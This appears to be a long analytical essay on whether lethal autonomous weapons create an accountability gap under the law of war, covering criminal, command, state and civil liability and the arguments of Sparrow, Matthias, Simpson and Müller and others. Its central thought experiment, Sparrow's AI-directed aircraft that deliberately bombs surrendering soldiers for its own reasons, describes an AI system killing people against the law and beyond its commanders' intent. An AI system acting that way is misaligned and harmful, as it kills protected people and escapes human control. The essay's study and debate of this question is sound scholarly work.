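# The accountability gap argument for human control of autonomous weapons, and whether nominal human presence closes the gap

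## What accountability for an unlawful attack requires

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator stepping in to do so. One objection to such weapons is that if one kills a busload of civilians in breach of the law of war, and no soldier chose that target and nobody foresaw the strike, a court may find no one it can convict, or no one it can fairly convict. Lawyers call this an accountability gap. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the moral version, in which nobody had the control or the foresight that blame requires. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Andreas Matthias first used that term for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow later applied it to weapons.

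Opponents of autonomous weapons conclude that a person must stay in control of each one. The strength of that conclusion depends on who can be held legally responsible for an unlawful attack and what a prosecutor or claimant has to prove.

### Weapons and the people around them

As late as March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The closest is in a text that a group of governmental experts worked on for three years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group reached consensus on the text in 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) meeting transcript. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without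 an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet this definition if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. For example, a drone is an autonomous weapon under this definition if a soldier sets it to look for a certain type of tank in a certain valley and then leaves it to find and strike one.

The US military's definition, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, also depends on the operator's role. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the operator may also select a "specific target group", and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that nobody outside the Pentagon knows exactly what that phrase covers. CSIS's *Defining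 Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, explains the military shorthand that places people in, on or out of "the loop". A person in the loop must approve each attack before it happens. A person on the loop watches a weapon that attacks by itself and can stop it, but the attack goes ahead if that person does nothing or is too slow. A person out of the loop launches the weapon and has no part in what follows.

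A weapon that waits for approval is not autonomous in the Geneva sense. But the labels describe only the formal arrangement, and Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with someone on the loop if the supervision is too limited to make a difference. Some weapons also do not fit neatly into one category. Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) gives the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 as examples. Both are loitering munitions, which circle over an area and can strike once they detect something that meets preset conditions.

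### Three duties in attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on anyone who attacks.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An attack that strikes both without telling them apart is indiscriminate and breaches the same duty.
- **Proportionality.** Even an attack on a lawful target is unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. What counts is the expectation at the time, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach.
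- **Precautions.** Those who plan or carry out an attack must take constant care to spare civilians, for instance by verifying the target and choosing less harmful means where they can. They must also call the attack off if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful.

These duties bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. The GGE on LAWS reached provisional consensus on this point.

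A breach of IHL is not automatically a crime. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Marta Bo (2022) points out that neither of the two main treaties makes failing to take precautions a crime. Nor does either contain a separate war crime of attacking indiscriminately in breach of distinction, which she considers the most likely violation with an autonomous weapon. International courts have worked around this omission by prosecuting indiscriminate attacks as attacks directed at civilians, but the charge fits awkwardly because an indiscriminate attacker may not be aiming at civilians or at any particular target.

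### The routes to accountability

The most familiar route to accountability is a criminal trial. Under article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), the court can try only natural persons (human beings), whether they commit a crime alone, jointly or through someone else, order it, or assist it. Article 30 requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge, unless the statute provides otherwise. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, the accused must have wanted it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A mistake of fact excuses the accused if it removes that state of mind. For example, a gunner who honestly mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle did not intend to attack civilians.

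Under article 85 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, people commit a grave breach if they "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack and so cause death or serious injury. Whether "wilfully" covers more than "intent and knowledge" is disputed, as discussed below.

A person on the loop raises a further difficulty because they are usually accused of failing to act. Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute both describe war crimes as acts, such as launching or directing an attack. Most national legal systems also convict people for omissions when they had a duty to act, and Additional Protocol I obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a clause on omissions, and scholars still disagree about what the deletion implies. Even where the law covers omissions, Bo notes, the accused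 must have been capable of doing what the duty required. A supervisor with two seconds to respond and a frozen screen may have been unable to stop the attack despite having a duty to do so.

Command responsibility, in article 28 of the Rome Statute, sets a lower mental requirement. A military commander is guilty if forces under their effective control committed crimes, and the commander knew or should have known and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them for investigation. Because the doctrine requires a crime by someone under the commander, it may not reach an officer who fields an unreliable weapon, even if that officer should have known of the danger. Human Rights Watch argues that a robot has no mental state and so commits no crime for which the commander could be liable under article 28. In Mako's view, an officer who deploys a weapon with serious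 and foreseeable targeting defects could be liable under the existing doctrine. The wording favours Human Rights Watch, since article 28 refers to "forces" and "subordinates", and a missile is hard to describe as either. If a soldier deliberately sends the weapon into a village, an officer who knew and did nothing is still liable.

State responsibility does not depend on anyone being convicted. A state that breaches international law is responsible for the breach and must make reparation, and article 25 of the Rome Statute expressly leaves that duty unaffected. Mako sees a problem here too, because a machine's unpredictable behaviour is hard to attribute to a state when no person specifically directed it. The problem seems smaller when the state's own troops launched the weapon, since international law treats an army's conduct as the conduct of its state. The larger limitation is that state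 responsibility does not require any individual to answer for the attack.

In a civil case, victims sue for money and may need to prove only negligence. Human Rights Watch used the United States as its test case because the country is friendly to litigation, and found that victims would have little chance of succeeding. The US military is immune from suits over policy choices (probably including the choice of weapons), combat activities in wartime and acts in foreign countries. Contractors share much of this protection if they built the weapon to government specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. A plaintiff who got past the immunities would still have to prove that very complex software was defective, which civilian deaths alone would not prove. State immunity and classified evidence cause similar problems elsewhere, which is one reason some scholars propose "war torts",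 under which states would pay without proof of fault.

### Is recklessness enough?

Bo asks what would happen if an operator set an autonomous weapon to attack tanks and it attacked a bus full of civilians instead. If the operator is watching and could call off the attack, and the law treats failing to do so like an act, then guilt depends on the operator's state of mind.

| The operator who lets the attack run... | "Wilfully" in Additional Protocol I, on the Red Cross reading | Intent and knowledge in the Rome Statute |
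|---|---|---|
| wants to kill civilians | Yes | Yes |
| is practically certain that civilians will die | Yes | Yes |
| sees a risk to civilians and accepts it | Yes | Disputed; recklessness as such is not enough |
| never thinks of the risk | No | No |

The dispute is about the third row. Common-law systems call this state of mind recklessness, a conscious decision to run an unjustified risk. Continental systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees a result as possible and reconciles themselves to it. Lawyers disagree about whether *dolus eventualis* can satisfy the Rome Statute.

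The case for including recklessness rests largely on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I said that "wilfully" covers a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening", and excluded ordinary negligence. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted that explanation when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The appeals chamber agreed, and later judgments took the same approach. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law also describes war crimes as violations committed intentionally or recklessly. Human Rights Watch used the same definition in a letter to the US defence secretary after American forces destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing forty-two people.

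Brian Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, thinks this interpretation has little support. Cox, a former US Army legal adviser, traced the citations and found that the Galić trial chamber relied on the ICRC commentary alone and accepted it without discussion. The commentary relied on a survey of national laws, which differ, and on its own discussion of article 11 of the protocol, which concerns people in the enemy's power. The official French text uses *volontaire* in article 11 and *intentionnel* in article 85, but the commentators inferred that the meaning was the same because the English text uses "wilful" in both.

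Cox's deeper objection is that a guard has no reason to use force on a prisoner who poses no threat, whereas a soldier choosing targets is permitted to use force and usually has poor information. Applying a standard from prison camps to battlefields would turn many tragic accidents into war crimes. He concludes that recklessness suffices only in specific, limited conditions, and adds that the tribunal announced the standard for attacks on civilians but did not really apply it.

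The criticism of the sources is hard to answer, but it weakens the standard itself less, because an appeals chamber endorsed that standard and other chambers treated it as settled. The ICC has its own statute and does not have to follow those chambers, so for now a reckless operator's guilt may depend on which court hears the case.

That uncertainty matters especially for autonomous weapons because Bo and others expect the typical wrongdoer to be someone in a hurry who took a risk, knowing that the system sometimes misidentifies things but not fully understanding when. Some of these people are guilty of war crimes if recklessness is enough for guilt. Otherwise, perhaps no one is criminally responsible for the deaths.

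A broader rule would still leave many cases uncovered. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises an earlier article by Bo, reports her finding that in most scenarios people who work with targeting machines would not meet even the lower standards for the mental element. The machine changes what they perceive, and an operator who never grasped a risk cannot have accepted it. Legislators could deal with reckless operators by rewriting the mental element, but to deal with operators who did not know of the risk, they would have to punish ignorance or ensure that operators know more.

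### Explaining, being punished, paying

People who demand accountability may want any of three things, and a victim can get one without the others.

Accountability may require someone to explain what happened. The GGE on LAWS draft would require states to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. An investigation can establish why a weapon hit a bus without finding anyone guilty.

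Accountability for an unlawful attack may include punishing someone. Human Rights Watch defends punishment on the grounds that it deters future crimes, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, and helps people avoid blaming a whole nation or group. These reasons all presuppose that the person convicted is guilty.

Accountability may also take the form of compensation. Under a no-fault scheme, victims would need to prove only that the weapon harmed them. Human Rights Watch denies that this amounts to accountability, because it neither condemns anyone nor shows that justice has been done. That seems right if accountability means punishment, but a family that has lost its income may reasonably rank the three forms of accountability differently.

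### The argument for human control

The accountability argument can now be set out in full.

1. Some attacks with autonomous weapons will violate the law of war.
2. Someone must answer for such violations.
3. A machine cannot answer for them.
4. Unless a person controls the weapon, no person can justly answer for them either.
5. Therefore a person must control the weapon.

Campaigners often reduce this to one sentence. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V*, delivered to the Geneva talks in March 2026, says that responsibility and accountability are possible only with "meaningful human control". The phrase means that the human has enough information, time, authority and understanding to exercise control, though its exact meaning is disputed.

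Almost everyone accepts that violations will occur. Even those who expect autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than soldiers expect some. Few dispute that the machine itself cannot be held accountable, since the International Criminal Court tries only human beings and a robot would neither fear a sentence nor be aware of one.

Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar sympathetic to autonomous weapons, observed in 2023 that the law already lets many wartime deaths go unpunished, which weakens the demand that someone must answer. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller argues that the accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability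 Gaps*, concedes that the existing gap is real but rejects it as a fixed standard. She argues that armies too readily use the word "mistake" for failures that run through their whole targeting process. She also doubts that anyone can compare the two gaps, because human and machine errors affect each other and there are no good statistics on the human ones.

Heller's point does mean the premise needs to be stated more carefully. The law does not require a culprit for every civilian death, so the premise has to be that autonomy removes culprits who would otherwise exist. Any estimate of how many it removes is a prediction, since no court had tried a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system when Bo wrote.

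The argument depends mostly on the claim that without control no person can *justly* answer. Sparrow's defence of this claim, which uses the example of a weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers, is the best known. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since even Human Rights Watch accepts that a commander who deliberately misused such a weapon would be guilty. Launching a weapon one cannot control may also be wrong in itself, whatever happens afterwards, and the GGE on LAWS draft prohibits use where the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires. But to prosecute that as a war crime, a prosecutor would again have to prove the mental element, which raises the same problem as the case of the reckless operator. The claim is most plausible for harm that nobody involved intended or had good reason to foresee.

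### Nominal and narrow involvement

If the argument succeeds, it shows that accountability requires human control, but not that any human presence is enough. Bo warns that a person in the loop does not necessarily exercise meaningful judgement. Two kinds of weak involvement need separate names.

Involvement is nominal when a person is formally part of the decision but lacks the information, time or authority to change the outcome. An example would be an operator who sees a dot marked "hostile" but no camera picture, and has ten seconds to press "confirm" under standing orders to trust the system.

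Involvement is narrow when a person makes a real decision about one step but has little part in the earlier steps and knows little about them. For example, an officer spends an hour reviewing a file on a building, checking the location and the likely civilian harm. She is free to refuse the strike, but she approves it without knowing why the software picked that building.

The operator with ten seconds controls almost nothing, so convicting him would punish him for being at his station. The officer's case is harder because she made a decision and could have asked more questions. Asking whether the person was in, on or out of the loop doesn't settle either case. Both were in the loop, but someone who launches a well-tested weapon into an empty stretch of sea, and then has no further say, may control the result better than either of them.

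In any given case, it matters what the person knew about the target and about how the machine had arrived at it, and what they could change with the time and authority they had. It also matters whom courts, investigators or the public held to account afterwards, and whether that person deserved it.

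## Sparrow's example: an autonomous weapon bombs surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines a military aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. The aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the bombing was deliberate. The machine identified the soldiers correctly and knew what its bombs would do. It also had a reason, though not one that could justify the killing. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted to frighten other troops who were watching. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did the same with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when there is no pilot.

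A real weapon might be more likely to bomb surrendering troops by mistake, because it failed to recognise the surrender. Sparrow took up that separate problem in *Twenty seconds to comply* (2015). Excluding such mistakes makes his example cleaner but less typical.

Sparrow's objection depends on the premise that an army fights justly only if someone is morally and legally responsible for the people it kills. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He adds the practical point that war crimes cannot be prosecuted if nobody is responsible for them. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents without a culprit, and objects only to weapons that make this the normal result. Anti-personnel mines are an older example of such weapons, since the soldier who lays a mine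 does not decide who steps on it.

### Ruling out the programmer, the officer and the machine

Blaming the programmers would be fair if they had been negligent, but Sparrow thinks they need not have been. They may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk by using it. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He clears the programmers on the premise that people are not responsible for what they could neither control nor predict.

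Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for whomever they hit. Sparrow agrees that the comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, and he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like that. But smart weapons are attractive because they pick their targets well. If a weapon really chooses its targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer. This step needs the stronger premise that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does.

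That premise is the weakest part of the argument. Soldiers are autonomous agents too, and under command responsibility an officer can answer for a soldier's crime without the soldier being excused. Sparrow also does not say at what point the officer stops being responsible, and he admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious".

Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. If it later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending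 machines.

Sparrow compares this to the use of child soldiers. A child makes enough decisions that the adults in charge do not fully control what happens, but understands too little to deserve punishment. He expects autonomous weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. He accepts that an army could still declare the officer responsible, but objects that the officer would then sometimes be punished for something outside their control. Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer.

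Sparrow thought a rule requiring a human operator to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. He doubted the rule would last, because waiting for approval takes time and depends on a communications link that the enemy can attack. He also saw that approval might not be enough. In his example, a fighter pilot's computer turns sensor data into icons that mark each object as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, the pilot made the final decision but relied on the computer's interpretation.

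### Matthias and the machines that learn

Three years before Sparrow, Andreas Matthias described a similar problem in *The responsibility gap* without assuming that machines choose anything in a deep sense. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers this control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects.

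Matthias then describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician or anyone else, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns which ground is easy to cross by storing pictures of terrain it has already covered. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars.

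Some machines learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias does not think statistics solve the problem. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will not make an error, so he thinks the figure does not help decide who is responsible if it does make one.

Matthias's argument requires only that a machine be unpredictable, so it is easier to apply to real weapons than Sparrow's. It is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery. If an army instead freezes a weapon's software and tests that version thousands of times, its officers will know much more about the weapon than the makers of a constantly changing lift know about the lift. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without properly disclosing its dangers, even if nobody is responsible for what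 the lift later does. Likewise, an officer may be responsible for deciding to launch a weapon even if nobody is responsible for what it then does.

Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic and that law and morality had to adapt, whereas Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such machines as weapons.

### What a court could do about the bombing

Killing soldiers who have surrendered is a war crime under the Rome Statute, but a prosecutor would struggle to find a defendant with the required state of mind. Human Rights Watch points out that the officer did not order the bombing. The officer could be directly guilty only if launching the aircraft amounted to an intention to commit the crime. Even if someone did have that intention, the evidence might be unclear, because the operator and the programmers have both given the machine something like orders and can blame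 each other.

Command responsibility does not easily close the accountability gap, because a machine does not commit a crime that the officer could have failed to prevent. Alessandra Spadaro adds in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a subordinate differs from controlling a weapon.

Human Rights Watch also considers what would happen if a court treated the machine as a soldier anyway. To be held responsible, the officer would need to have had information alarming enough to call for an inquiry. It is unclear what would count, since one aircraft bombing surrendering troops could be a warning about that aircraft alone or about every aircraft with the same software. The officer must also have had effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crime. Nobody can punish a machine, and prevention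 may be impossible if the machine acts too fast or the radio link fails.

Autonomous weapons differ most from human soldiers at the first offence. A soldier who unexpectedly murders prisoners is guilty, even though the officer may be innocent. When a machine does the same, there may be no guilty person until someone has warned the officer, and the machine can repeat the act in the meantime. Human Rights Watch calls this interval an "accountability-free period".

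The families of the dead soldiers could try to sue, but in the United States the government's immunity would probably block the suit. Suing the officer personally would rarely help, since federal employees are mostly immune too. American courts interpret the government's immunity for events abroad broadly. In one case that Human Rights Watch cites, an engineer died in a take-off crash at an American airbase in Canada, and his estate could not sue because the crash happened abroad. British judges have been somewhat more open to suits against the government. They let the families of British soldiers killed in Iraq sue their own government, but said that high-level policy and decisions in the heat of battle would stay immune.

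A manufacturer loses one of its defences if the army approved its design without really reviewing it or bought a standard product, but it would still have its immunity for acts in wartime.

### Changing what the officer knew

Sparrow's description leaves out what the officer knew before the launch, and the officer's guilt depends mostly on that.

| Before the launch, the officer... | Guilty of a war crime? | Is there a gap? |
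|---|---|---|
| wants the surrendering soldiers dead and uses the aircraft to kill them | Yes | No |
| knows that the aircraft always attacks people who surrender, and sends it to where troops are surrendering | Yes, because the result is practically certain | No |
| knows that it attacks surrendering troops in 5% of encounters | Disputed | Possibly |
| has seen good test results and had no warning | No | Yes |

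An officer who wants the surrendering soldiers dead is using the aircraft as a murder weapon. Human Rights Watch accepts that the machine's choice of targets would not excuse the officer, just as an officer who orders a massacre is not excused because the troops picked the victims.

The case is harder if the aircraft attacked surrendering troops in 5% of its encounters with them in tests. An officer who launches it on one mission, with one such encounter, expects that nothing unlawful will happen. Whether accepting the 5% risk makes the officer guilty depends on the law on recklessness, which is unsettled. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unlawful bombing in *n* encounters is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 encounters and reaches 99% at 90. A general who approves the aircraft for a campaign with 90 such encounters can therefore be practically certain that it will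 kill surrendering soldiers.

The calculation suggests that investigators should look at the people who test and approve weapons as well as those who launch them. It doesn't follow that the general is a war criminal. A few soldiers in any large human army will probably shoot prisoners, but people don't usually consider it murder to send that army to war.

An average error rate can also hide when a weapon fails, because software tends to fail consistently under the same conditions. An aircraft with a 5% error rate might hold fire whenever soldiers surrender in the desert but attack every group that waves a white flag in snow. An officer who knows only the average takes a small risk by launching it, but one who knows about the snow and launches in winter is practically certain of the result, and so is guilty even under the strict reading of the Rome Statute. Detailed testing therefore shrinks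 the gap by preventing some bombings and by leaving fewer officers who can truthfully say they did not know.

If the aircraft passed thorough tests and nobody had any reason to suspect it, the officer is innocent, and so probably is everyone else. The gap looks large partly because Sparrow gave the machine a motive. A human pilot who bombed the soldiers for that motive would have been guilty, so replacing the pilot with a machine removes someone who could be blamed. But if the aircraft had mistaken the surrendering soldiers for fighters, a pilot who honestly made the same mistake would have been innocent too, which is Heller's point about wartime errors that already go unpunished.

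### The officer chose to launch it

Nobody forced the officer to launch the aircraft, and Vincenzo Calderonio (2025) builds an argument on this fact in *The Start Button Problem*. The paper's example is an automated car factory that runs only after a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots improvise a substitute and produce a car that nobody designed. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they were executing a program that allowed for adaptation and could not have refused to start, whereas a person can stay in bed when the alarm clock rings.

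Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's officer. The officer had control, since they could have left the weapon switched off, and could foresee that an autonomous weapon might make errors. The launch was the last human decision that contributed to the deaths. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) also rejects the premise that commanders have too little control to be responsible.

This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that the machine's choice displaces the officer's. If the machine is not an agent, it makes no choice that could take responsibility away from the officer. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015) use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to reach the same conclusion even for a machine with some autonomy. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children, and he is plainly responsible for the killings they committed,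 although they made their own decisions. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, even if they are nearly competent.

The start button is a weaker answer to Matthias. The officer controlled whether the aircraft flew, but not whom it bombed. Foreseeing that some error may happen is also different from foreseeing this one. Drivers know that cars sometimes kill people, but we don't blame careful drivers for hidden brake defects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal liability usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They warn that blaming people without these may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

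Calderonio seems to recognize the difficulty. He writes that holding the person at the button entirely responsible for the improvised car "may be too much", and that his argument may narrow the gap without entirely closing it, though he later says that the officer is open to moral blame. I would claim only that the officer is responsible for the decision to launch. That is enough to blame the officer if the decision was reckless or careless, but if it was reasonable and the weapon was well tested, the gap is no narrower than before.

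### Sharing the blame, or accepting it in advance

Perhaps several people share the responsibility. Simpson and Müller trace it up the chain of command to senior officers and politicians. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions rather than to anything inherent in the technology. This fits the 5% case well, because somebody approved the aircraft despite its record. But if the programmers, testers and officers all took proper care, none of them is at fault. One could reply that fielding a machine nobody can fully predict is never proper care, but that leads back to the problem of proving the mental element.

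In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could volunteer to give a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do, even with no causal link to it beyond that promise. In return, they propose, the volunteer would enjoy the prestige of the office. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a similar proposal in 2022. As *A Moral Bind?* (2023) describes it, armies could use an autonomous weapon only if a person had accepted responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended.

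Volunteering meets part of Sparrow's complaint, since an officer who freely agreed to these terms can hardly call them unfair. It also gives the victims' families someone who must explain what happened, and gives that person a strong reason to insist on testing. But criminal punishment requires wrongdoing, and promising to take the blame does not make the officer guilty. No court would let a father serve his son's prison sentence, even if he offered. The arrangement therefore suits resignations and compensation better than criminal punishment.

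### Tolerating the gap

Simpson and Müller concede that nobody would be to blame for some deaths, but argue that armies may use the weapons anyway. They compare a weapon to a bridge, which engineers must build to withstand the conditions it will probably face. The engineers are to blame if they used too much sand in the concrete. If the bridge falls after rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted resources. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". For an autonomous weapon, it might allow, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every hundred on combatants. Engineers who miss the standard are to blame for the resulting deaths, as are officers who use the weapon outside its limits. If everyone meets their obligations and the weapon still kills a civilian, nobody is to blame for that death.

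They set two conditions on the standard. The weapon must put enemy non-combatants at less risk of unjust death than an army of human soldiers would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows.

Simpson and Müller consider how a policy distributes risk as well as how many people die in total. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 of them will die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk to 1 in 100,000 for a million people. Simpson and Müller object to this policy because it sacrifices the million for everyone else. Another policy removes the risk for half the people and halves it for the rest, which is unequal but leaves everybody safer. They place autonomous weapons in this second category because one side's soldiers leave the battlefield and the other side's civilians are safer than they would have been.

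A defender of Sparrow can reply that safety does not satisfy the demand for respect, because a widow may accept that the risk was low and still want somebody to answer for her husband's death. But Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and he objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. A weapon that nearly always hits its commander's intended target does not seem to be one of them.

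The argument is more vulnerable on the facts. Simpson and Müller say that scientists disagree about whether autonomous weapons would lower the risk to civilians, and they call the question deep and difficult. If the weapons would not lower that risk, Simpson and Müller's own conditions rule them out, regardless of who is accountable.

### A theorem about groups of people and machines

Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to establish mathematically when a fair division of responsibility is impossible. They consider groups of people and AI agents and give every member, human or machine, a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. A fair division has to meet four conditions:

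- **Attributability.** Only members who causally affected the outcome have a share.
- **Foreseeability.** No member's share is larger than the probability that the member could assign to the outcome in advance.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member's share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups that contain a feedback loop, in which people and machines respond to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Call the lowest such product in the loop Λ. They argue that there are outcomes which no member of the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ, and for which nobody outside the loop is responsible. In a loop of *n* members, the shares then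 add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). They cannot reach 1 if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

where *n* is the size of the smallest loop. With one operator and one weapon, the threshold is 0.5. If Λ is 0.6, each of them can bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to nobody. Extra audits cannot fix this unless they also reduce the machine's autonomy.

The result depends on three more assumptions. Each machine's behaviour must be a mixture of what its supervisor would want and a policy of its own. Members must be able to foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it. The members' reactions to one another must also settle into a single stable pattern. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which checks that the model is consistent but not whether real systems behave like it.

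The foreseeability condition poorly matches how we assign blame. If a sniper shoots at a surrendering soldier from so far away that the bullet has a 30% chance of hitting, and it hits, the sniper is fully responsible, yet the condition would cap the sniper's share at 0.3. The limit on foresight also doesn't seem to follow in general, because someone who knows nothing about a machine's reasoning can still predict an outcome that happens nearly every time. *The Accountability Horizon* includes a term for this base rate in one bound in its appendix, but leaves it out of the main proof.

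The theorem does not apply to Sparrow's aircraft. The officer launches it and has no further part, so influence runs in one direction and there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that a fair division of responsibility is always possible in such one-way systems, however autonomous the machine. But machines receive shares too. A division that gave the aircraft 95% of the responsibility could count as complete and still leave the prosecutor with nobody to charge.

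A crew that watches and corrects a weapon forms a loop with it if the weapon adapts to the corrections. But for Λ to exceed even the lowest threshold of 0.5, more than half of the weapon's actions would have to fall outside what its operator would approve, and few armies would keep such a weapon. Everyone's reactions are also unlikely to settle into a stable pattern in combat.

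## The proposal that every weapon must depend on a person who controls it

If nobody can fairly be held accountable for what a weapon does by itself, one remedy is to forbid weapons that act by themselves. A person would have to control each weapon, and the weapon would depend on that person to act. Someone could then be held accountable for every strike because they had decided on it.

### Control and dependence

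The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta argues in his University of Pretoria thesis, *The challenges of increased autonomy in weapon systems* (2015), that weapons without meaningful human control may leave victims with nobody to hold responsible, which would defeat their right to a remedy. He doubts that such machines are weapons in the strict sense, and he warns states to be wary of accepting "robot combatants". He also rejects two ways of closing the accountability gap without human control: splitting responsibility among several people, and applying command responsibility to machines. He later examined the term itself in *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems* (2017). *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* cites that article for the warning that people who trust a machine too much become complacent.

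Akkus (2020) states most plainly that every weapon must depend on a person who controls it, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, a thesis that covers much the same ground as Chengeta's. International law does not define meaningful human control, so Akkus turns to the tests that courts use to decide whether one party controlled another.

The best-known of these tests comes from a 1986 case in which the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the United States was responsible for crimes by the contras, Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and financed. The court asked whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect part of the American state, which lawyers call the strict control test. It also asked whether the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the crimes took place. It answered no to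 both questions, although it found that the United States had broken international law in other ways.

Akkus carries the two ideas over to weapons. A person must be responsible for selecting the target and for deciding to strike, and without that person's input the system "should be incapable of carrying out these functions". (In the same summary Akkus also calls it appropriate to accept weapons without meaningful human control, which is hard to square with this conclusion.)

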